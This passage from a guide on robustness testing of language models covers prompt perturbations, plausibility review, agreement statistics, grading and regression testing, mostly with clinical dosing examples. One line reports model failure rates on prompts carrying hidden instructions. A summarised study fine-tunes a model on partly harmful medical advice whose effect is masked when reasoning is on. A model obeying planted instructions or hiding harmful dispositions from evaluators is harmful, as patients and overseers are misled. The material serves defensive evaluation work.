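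The review classified the whole study as implausible, citing only the gender swap. The writing styles would have been a better reason. The study also included summaries and simulated doctor-patient conversations, which could have justified classifying it as mixed.

### Stress tests and plausible tests

Chang and colleagues recommend keeping attacks as stress tests, to find ways the system can fail, and also running plausible tests, to estimate how it will behave in routine use. They also recommend separating stress tests of situations that could arise in a clinic from those of situations that are only technically possible.

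An attack on a realistic case can still produce an unrealistic prompt, so the altered prompts need checking even when the original cases are realistic, as they were in the second part of Pan and colleagues' audit.

Results for prompts with hidden instructions should be kept separate from results for prompts with ordinary omissions. Suppose a model fails on 40% of the first kind and 2% of the second. The average, 21%, is far from both rates. A hospital might respond to the 40% failure rate by screening incoming files, and use the 2% rate to decide whether nurses can rely on the model's answers.

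### Whom to ask and what they should rate

The best reviewers are people who do the work and have used a language model for it. Chen and colleagues dropped five of their 57 survey responses because the respondents had never used one to write code. A ward nurse knows better than a senior pharmacist how nurses ask about a dose, though the pharmacist may be the right person to confirm it. If patients will use the system, the reviewers should include patients or staff who read patients' messages.

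The reviewers should answer three questions about each prompt:

1. Could this situation occur?
2. Would someone ask a language model about it?
3. Would they write it like this?

Testers can easily forget to check whether someone in the situation would consult a chatbot about it. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, asked six school social workers to think aloud while reading generated prompts about classroom problems. One had seen all the situations that year. But several pointed out that some prompts described isolated incidents, such as a teacher not helping a child open a snack bag. One said they would look for a pattern before consulting a chatbot, and would never consult one about something that needed immediate action. Similarly, a nurse may need to know a drug dose during a cardiac arrest but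 is unlikely to type a question about it.

Reviewers need a description of each score. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, uses separate scales for whether a situation could occur and how faithfully the test reproduces it. With small changes, the scales also suit prompts:

| Score | Could it occur? | How faithful is the prompt? |
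|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, or only in a test | Incoherent |
| 2 | Technically possible but contrived | Crude imitation |
| 3 | Plausible in some workplaces | Simplified, but keeps the main difficulty |
| 4 | Recognisable from real work | Faithful, with small simplifications |
| 5 | Someone has observed or documented it | Almost exactly as it happens |

A language model assigned the scores in that study, so they don't establish what a practitioner would recognise. Automatic measures of style have a similar limitation. Truong and colleagues found that the social workers strongly preferred the writing style of prompts generated with detailed expert guidance, but an automatic measure didn't reflect that preference. The measure compared the prompts with examples that several social workers had polished together, whose style may not match how any of them writes alone.

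The team should also mix real prompts into the sample without labelling them. If reviewers reject 20% of the real prompts, rejecting 25% of the perturbed ones isn't alarming. Prompts written by experts can't replace the real ones. In *Syn-STARTS* (2025), three clinical experts couldn't distinguish generated emergency cases from cases that other experts had written, but both sets could differ from real emergencies in the same way.

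### Measuring agreement

If two reviewers often disagree, their average rating means little. Suppose two nurses independently judge 50 perturbed dosing prompts:

| | Nurse B: plausible | Nurse B: implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse A: plausible | 35 | 6 |
| Nurse A: implausible | 4 | 5 |

They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. But both accept most prompts, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

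κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Nurse A accepts 82% of the prompts and nurse B 78%, so:

p_e = 0.82 × 0.78 + 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.68

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.38 is modest. For comparison, Chen and colleagues reached 0.74 when two of them judged whether their perturbed prompts were effective and natural.

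Kappa can be misleading when almost every prompt is plausible. If two nurses accept the same 48 of the 50 prompts and each rejects a different one of the remaining two, they agree 96% of the time but kappa is −0.02. The team should report the plain agreement rate too. It can also add a few absurd prompts, such as one with a weight in hectograms, to check that the reviewers reject them.

Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement among more than two reviewers or on a scale from 1 to 5, and it can treat a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) used it in *AIReg-Bench*, where legal experts rated how well documents about fictional AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. Alpha was 0.651, but rose to 0.786 without two reviewers, one consistently strict and the other lenient. Marino and colleagues kept all the ratings because excluding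 reviewers after seeing the results could bias those results. The experts were rating compliance rather than plausibility, but strict or lenient reviewers can lower alpha on any rating scale.

An overall agreement figure can also hide one reviewer who differs from the rest. In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026), three experts compared the psychological plausibility of simulated people seeking help, choosing one of two options or "both". The first two agreed with each other 80% of the time, but the third agreed with them only 30% and 31% of the time. The team should find out whether such a reviewer misunderstood the question or knows something the others don't.

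### Settling disputes

Reviewers should record their ratings before discussing them, so that the team can measure their agreement. Chang and colleagues had two physicians discuss their disagreements and, if they still couldn't agree, asked a third, senior specialist to decide.

One specific, credible example should be enough to keep a prompt, so a majority vote is a poor way to decide whether it could occur. If two nurses have never seen a child's weight in pounds but a third sees it every week in records from another hospital, a vote would wrongly reject a prompt that uses pounds. The team can record that the prompt is common in some places and rare in others, and give it less weight when estimating everyday performance.

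Disputes about wording are easier to resolve because the reviewers can rewrite the prompt. If they accept the situation but not the phrasing, the team should keep the situation, fix the rule that produced the phrasing, and have someone else review the new prompts.

### Using real prompts

Experts can be wrong about how other people write, especially the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios. Most participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The models named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants.

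Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" Neither exam questions nor patients simulated by a language model predicted the results with real people. The models are old and the participants were imagining their symptoms, but the study gives good reason to doubt that complete, tidy prompts represent what patients write.

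Logs of real use can correct such assumptions, and some hospitals have large ones. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* draws on 30,503 conversations from a children's hospital, with identifying details removed. An ethics board reviewed the project. A team can use logs in five steps:

1. Get permission and remove names, record numbers and other identifying details.
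2. Take a random sample from each group of users, so that the heaviest users don't dominate.
3. Count typing errors, abbreviations, missing facts and follow-up questions.
4. Set the perturbation rules to produce these features at similar rates.
5. Keep some real prompts aside for the unlabelled comparison with perturbed ones.

A team may also learn from logs that it is testing the wrong task. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) analysed 482 conversations between 28 physicians and an assistant built into their hospital's records. The most common tasks were summarising, finding information and drafting notes. A test set of only diagnosis questions would miss most of that work.

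A perturbation that doesn't appear in the logs could still occur. If a random sample of 500 prompts contains no weights in pounds, the true share could still be as high as 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That would be 60 prompts a month in a hospital that logs 10,000. A rare prompt still belongs in the test set if it could lead to an overdose.

Logs also become outdated as use changes. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month trial in which use shifted from clinical reasoning and administration towards documentation, summaries and research. Only 20 clinicians reported on their use at the start and 17 at the end, so the shift is uncertain, but it's a good reason to take a new sample after the first few months.

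### Law and finance

Other domains can use the same three questions, but what counts as plausible changes:

| Kind of test | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt promotes a false or weak claim | Normal when a lawyer wants the best argument for a weak case | Possible when a loan applicant overstates their income |
| The test changes a personal attribute | Normal in a hypothetical question, such as "What if the tenant were a company?" | Useful for checking whether a lender treats men and women equally |
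| A placeholder replaces information | Normal if a court has blacked out a name | Normal if a spreadsheet shows "#N/A" |

All three would be suspect under a strict reading of the medical rules. A team in law or finance should therefore write its own rules, based on who will use the system and which documents they will give it.

Marino and colleagues specified both a writer and a reader when they asked legal experts whether each of 120 generated documents looked like something a large company in Europe might hand to its compliance assessor. Three experts rated each document from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings in writing. The median rating was 4. A bank could similarly ask whether a prompt looks like something a branch employee would send about a customer's loan.

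Legal transcripts also let testers compare generated text directly with real text. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), experts read a lawyer's questions to a witness and two sets of answers, one from the real transcript and one from a model, unlabelled and in random order. Each set contained four answers so that the experts could judge whether the witness remained consistent. A tester can use the same method for perturbed prompts that unfold over several messages, such as a conversation in which a client mentions a missed deadline only after the third question.

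## Running the tests and measuring the failures

Once the prompts have passed the checks for validity and plausibility, the team can run them. This takes little effort, but choices about settings, scoring and statistics can produce false failures or hide real ones.

### Fixing the model version and settings

The tester should record everything that could affect an answer: the exact model version, the date, the fixed instructions, the length limit, the reasoning setting and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. The product name isn't enough, because a provider can change a hosted model without renaming it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suspected such a change when a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. Ordinary variation could also explain the failure, since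 some of their prompts passed in one run and failed in another.

Tests should use the same model settings that users will have. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on calculations that medical physicists do, such as how much radiation a treatment machine should deliver. On one kind of calculation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 1 of 20 right at its default setting and 6 of 20 at high reasoning effort.

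Testing a model only with reasoning switched on can also hide a problem. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked no worse than after training on correct advice alone, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A team that might later turn reasoning off to save money should therefore test both settings.

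In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to make answers vary less, unless the team wants to study the model at that temperature. A question that the model normally gets right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, and a 40% question one it always gets wrong. The score then depends more on which questions the tester chose, and repeating them can't average that out.

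### Running pairs and repeating the source prompts

The tester runs the source prompts and their perturbed versions with the same settings and in mixed order. If all the source prompts ran on Monday and all the perturbed ones on Tuesday, a change in the service overnight would look like an effect of the perturbation.

The tester should also run every source prompt at least twice. Kaplan calls the comparison between two sets of answers from an unchanged model a *null test*. Any difference between the two sets is noise. Kaplan cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the same version gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

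Random variation between runs can look like an effect of the perturbation. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each dosing prompt correctly on any run. If the same prompt is run twice, the chance that only one answer is correct is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. So if correctness changed in 15% of the pairs of original and perturbed prompts, that would be no evidence that the perturbation mattered.

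Unlike LLMorph's reruns of failed tests, these repeats measure ordinary variation, so the tester can ask if the perturbed prompts produce more of it.

This check matters most for open-ended tasks. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 items of customer feedback and asked for the main themes. In an average pair of runs, about three quarters of the themes had no match in the other run. A program matched themes by the similarity of their names, so some of the mismatches may be only differences in wording. Bagal and colleagues also point out that a system can repeat a wrong answer, so consistency doesn't establish correctness.

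More repeats make the scores more precise, but the benefit soon shrinks. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, answering each question K times multiplies the variance of the average score by:

(1 + 2/K) / 3

Collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. So after a few repeats, a team gains more by writing new templates.

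### Comparing each answer with the expected behaviour

The program then has to decide if each answer passes. Suppose the expected answer is "The child should get a single dose of 200 mg." Four common methods make different mistakes:

| Method | Good answer it may reject | Bad answer it may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with "200 mg" | "0.2 g" | A correct dose that the model reached by a wrong method |
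| Number within 1% of the correct dose | "Two hundred milligrams", if the program reads only digits | 504 mg, when the maximum is 500 mg |
| Similarity to the expected sentence | "200 mg" | "The child should get a single dose of 2,000 mg" |
| Language model as judge | A correct answer in an unusual form | A fluent explanation that ends with the wrong dose |

For doses, a good grading program finds the final number, converts the unit and applies a tolerance. Nusrat's grader does this and rejects answers that give a range or list alternatives. But when Nusrat traced the failures of the three strongest models in a trial run, three problems came from how the grader read answer formats. A team should try its grader on a few dozen real responses before the main run.

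### Choosing a numerical tolerance

A tolerance should be wide enough to allow for rounding but narrow enough to catch mistakes. Nusrat varied the inputs of each calculation by up to 0.05%, observed how much the answer changed, and chose the narrowest standard tolerance that covered both this change and rounding. For most kinds of calculation, this was 1%.

Nusrat also checked which mistakes grading would miss. The developers of a clinical calculator can list the errors people make, such as leaving out a correction, and calculate the wrong answer each would produce. Nusrat did this for 97 kinds of error at up to three levels of difficulty. When an error's typical effect was at least twice the tolerance, grading caught it in 71% to 100% of cases. When the effect was smaller than the tolerance, grading caught it in at most 48% of cases, and it never caught the omission of two small corrections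 in a beam calibration. In the dosing example, a tester can avoid most of this problem by using weights such as 64 kg, where ignoring the maximum changes the answer by 28%.

*From Scores to Steps* (2025) proposes checking four parts of a medical calculation separately: the formula, the values taken from the prompt, the arithmetic and the final answer. This takes more work than checking only the final answer, but it can show when the model reached a correct dose by luck. It also separates arithmetic errors from misread prompts, which need different fixes.

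The expected answer can be wrong too. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports more than 20 errors in the programs that calculate the answers for a medical benchmark. One program multiplied instead of dividing to convert a unit, and another gave four points instead of six at a boundary value. In Nusrat's test, the grader marked nine answers from the four best models wrong, but four of these followed the official guidance on points that the questions misstated or left open.

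### Similarity scores and language-model judges

A similarity score needs a cut-off, and Ma and colleagues describe choosing one as a key challenge. No cut-off works well for doses, because similarity misses a wrong number in an answer just as it does in a prompt. Similarity is best used only to find responses that a person should read.

A judge can recognise equivalent answers and assess whether a response asked for the missing weight. But judges have biases. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* lists a preference for longer answers and sensitivity to the order of answers. A perturbation that makes responses longer could therefore change their scores without changing their quality.

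The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also add uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found in two applications that ignoring such choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small. Adding more test prompts doesn't remove this error, because the same judge grades them all.

A team can measure a judge's mistakes by having experts label a sample of responses. If r is the true failure rate, d the share of real failures that the judge detects and f the share of good answers that it wrongly fails, the judge will on average report a failure rate of:

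d × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose d is 90%, f is 3% and the team accepts a true failure rate of at most 5%. The judge would then report a failure rate of 7.35% for a system exactly at that limit, so the team would compare the judge's results with 7.35%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a statistical test along these lines, in which a judge grades many responses and people label a small set. The 7.35% threshold needs a margin for error, because a small labelled set gives only rough values of d and f.

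Judge errors matter less when the team only wants to know if a system has changed. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after the change. But this fails if the judge can't detect the problem at all. For example, a judge that misses every overdose will show no change when an update doubles the number of overdoses.

Some responses contain no answer to grade because the model refused, ran out of space or ignored the required format. Excluding them raises the model's score. In Nusrat's test, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 98.5% on the calculations it completed but 90.0% on all of them, a gap mostly due to responses that were blocked or interrupted. The tester should count missing answers as failures when the model should have answered, and also report them separately, because a blocked answer has different consequences from one that would cause an overdose.

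### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

If scoring is too rigid, a model can seem to fail when only the form of its answer has changed. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of models' reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of the instructions.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, the usual method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. Under this method, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the 12 wordings. When the model wrote out an answer and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged it, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. Judging written answers also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between wordings from 0.30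 to 0.92.

That comparison changed both how the models answered and how the answers were scored, so it doesn't isolate the judge's effect. On mathematics problems, a program that simplified expressions and recognised equivalent ones gave results about as stable as the judge's, so a judge isn't essential.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely an artefact of scoring. Their own human check supports this for average accuracy but not for individual questions. People graded the answers to 50 sampled questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings. Only 73% of the questions had the same result every time, and only 52% did for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Any single rewording would change the result for fewer than the remaining 27% of questions. Average accuracy can stay steady despite these changes because gains and losses can cancel out.

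The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, but the practical lesson is still useful. If accuracy falls after rewording, the tester should first read the failures to see whether the answers are wrong or merely look different.

### Accuracy drop, flip rate and failure rate

Because an average can hide changes in both directions, a report should include more than one measure. For n pairs of prompts:

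accuracy drop = (correct answers to source prompts − correct answers to perturbed prompts) / n

flip rate = pairs in which the answer changes / n

failure rate = tests that don't meet the expected behaviour / n

The accuracy drop measures the net loss of correct answers. The flip rate counts every changed answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. It is informative for invariance tests, but a high flip rate is desirable when the answer should change, such as after an edit to the patient's weight. The failure rate works for every kind of test, including those with no source answer to compare, such as a request for missing information.

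### A worked case with 120 pairs

Suppose a team runs 120 invariance tests and gets these results:

| | Perturbed prompt right | Perturbed prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source prompt right | 96 | 14 |
| Source prompt wrong | 4 | 6 |

Of the 120 prompt pairs, the model answers both prompts correctly in 96, only the source prompt in 14, and only the perturbed prompt in 4. It therefore gets 110 source prompts right (91.7%) and 100 perturbed prompts right (83.3%), an accuracy drop of 8.3 percentage points. Correctness changes in 18 pairs (15%).

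The flip rate could be from 15% to 20%, depending on how many of the six pairs that were wrong both times contain two different wrong answers. The failure rate depends on the expected behaviour. If a pass requires the correct dose on the perturbed prompt, 20 tests fail (16.7%). If a pass requires only that the perturbed prompt gets the same answer as the original prompt did, the failure rate equals the flip rate.

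McNemar's test checks if the drop could be due to chance. It ignores the 102 pairs in which correctness didn't change. If the perturbation had no effect, each of the other 18 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 is:

p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸ = 0.031

The numbers in brackets show how many ways there are to get zero, one, two, three or four heads in 18 tosses. This is the exact version of the test, which *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software package for comparing evaluation results, uses when fewer than 25 pairs change.

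A confidence interval is more informative than the p-value. Miller recommends calculating it from the difference within each pair. Here the differences are 1 for 14 pairs, −1 for four and 0 for the rest, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 15.1 points. Treating the two sets of prompts as unrelated would widen the interval to roughly 0 to 17, because it ignores that some questions are hard in both versions. Even the narrower interval is too wide to show whether the defect is minor or serious.

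### Why prompts from one template aren't independent

Both calculations assume that the 120 pairs are independent. If they come from 12 templates with ten pairs each, they probably aren't, since one misread phrase can cause many failures.

Suppose nine of the 14 losses come from one template and the other nine changes are spread across nine different templates. Without the bad template, the model loses five answers and gains four, so almost the whole drop comes from one piece of text. The tester can account for this by resampling whole templates:

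1. Draw 12 templates at random from the 12, allowing repeats, and include all ten pairs each time a template comes up.
2. Calculate the accuracy drop for this new set.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

In about 35% of the draws, the bad template doesn't appear at all, and the average drop is then only about one point. In others, it appears two or three times. The interval runs from about −3 to +25 points, so the p-value of 0.03 greatly overstated the evidence. The team has good evidence of a problem with one template and little evidence about the rest.

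Miller's formula for clustered data, which adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, similarly raises the standard error in this case from 3.5 to 7.5 points. Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a benchmark that asks several questions about each passage of text. It nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics benchmark that repeats each question in several languages, which is closer to what a template does. Kaplan likewise resamples each question together with its six paraphrases.

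Another option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much difficulty varies between templates. The model uses one pooled estimate of this variation, which is only an approximation when some clusters contain more repetition than others (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026).

None of these methods can make up for having too few templates. The 120 dosing prompts from earlier all come from one template, so they support conclusions about that template and not about dosing questions in general.

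### Testing only the questions a model first got right

Testers often perturb only the questions the model answered correctly, since attacking an answer that is already wrong seems pointless. This selection can produce a drop in accuracy from random variation alone.

A model with a 90% chance of answering each dosing prompt correctly gets about 108 of 120 right on the first run, and the tester discards the other 12. If the perturbation has no effect, the model will get about 97 of the remaining 108 right on the second run, so accuracy will seem to have fallen from 100% to 90%. If the tester had kept the 12 discarded prompts, the model would have got about 11 of them right on the second run, bringing its total back to about 108.

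In the worked case, the same selection would leave 110 pairs, with 14 answers that became wrong, so the tester would report a drop of 12.7 points instead of 8.3. The MedQA audit by Pan and colleagues also began with correctly answered questions, so ordinary variation may account for some of its failures.

The simplest remedy is to keep all the pairs. If the tester has a good reason to select, they can run the source prompts twice, using the first run to select prompts and the second as a fair baseline for the perturbed prompts. In the example, the second run and the perturbed prompts would both score about 90%, and the false drop would disappear.

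Testing only the questions the old model got right is acceptable when the aim is to measure lost answers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the *negative flip rate* of an update as the share of questions the old model got right that the new one gets wrong. They studied five updates of small open models. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 121 and 296, and the new models failed 17 to 40 of these. A team should report gains alongside such losses and repeat the runs to see how many of the losses persist.

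### Averages that hide a severe failure

In Nusrat's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 93.7% of the 600 calculations right. But in 19 of the 20 calculations for one common treatment set-up, its answers matched those you would get by leaving out a correction for distance. Leaving it out raises the machine's setting by 3.0% to 6.5%. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss this repeated error.

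Averaging over perturbations can also hide large differences between them. Romanou and colleagues grouped their changes into four categories and recorded the worst result in each. Qwen3 8B lost 16.5 points when they added characters around the prompt and 0.6 points when they paraphrased it. The average loss across all four categories was 6.6 points.

The tester should report results for each perturbation, expected behaviour and severity level. In the dosing example, the tester should also report overdoses and underdoses separately.

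The more categories a team tests, the more likely it is that at least one will look bad by chance. If a team tests 12 independent categories in which nothing has changed, there is a 46% chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05. Holm's method corrects for this. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The p-value of 0.031 from the worked case would not be significant after this correction.

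The same correction matters when a team compares several models. Chandrahas applied it to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't significant. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't run a paired test, which might have separated more of the models.

One confirmed overdose proves that the model can make the error, so no significance test is needed. Statistics are needed to estimate how often it happens. If the team noticed a bad category only after looking at the results, it should confirm the failure rate on fresh prompts. Kaplan did this after a first run in which two of seven kinds of behaviour shifted while the overall score stayed the same.

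### Using the suite as a regression test

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed suite and running it whenever the model, the prompt or the document search method changes, and after major updates to the documents. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds that teams should stay on a fixed model version where the provider allows it and rerun the suite even after minor updates. If the old version is still available, the team should run both versions on the same prompts in the same week.

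The team should set release thresholds before it sees the new results. Chishti and colleagues give an example for a programming assistant: more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may violate the security rules. They chose these thresholds by intuition and acknowledge that nobody has established how to calibrate them. A threshold that is too strict blocks good updates because of noise, and one that is too loose lets bad updates through.

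*Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* proposes releasing an update only if it causes no critical failures and no statistically significant decline in protected categories. The second condition is easier to pass with a small test set, because a team that runs ten prompts will almost never find a significant decline. It's safer to require that the upper end of the confidence interval for the accuracy drop stay below a stated limit, such as 3 percentage points. If the old and new versions differ in correctness on 15% of prompts, the team needs about 1,440 independent prompts to measure the drop to within 2 percentage points either way.

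A model that passes every test may still make rare errors. If it recommends no overdoses in 300 independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true overdose rate is about 1%.

Severity weights help compare updates that differ in several ways, but they can hide the worst errors. Suppose an overdose counts as 10 points and a missing unit as 1. Update A gives two overdoses and leaves out five units, for a total of 25. Update B leaves out 30 units and makes no dosing errors, for a total of 30. Update A would rank higher despite its overdoses because its total is lower. The team should first reject any update with a confirmed critical failure and use the weights only to compare the rest.

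The suite will grow as the team adds tests for failures found in real use. The team should also hold back some templates from the people who edit the prompt, as Rehan did with the hidden tests, and run them only before a release. Once a held-back template has guided a fix, the team should move it to the ordinary suite and write a new one to replace it.

Running held-back templates on a hosted model reveals the prompts to the model's provider, as in Nusrat's test, so each template is fully unseen only the first time the team uses it.
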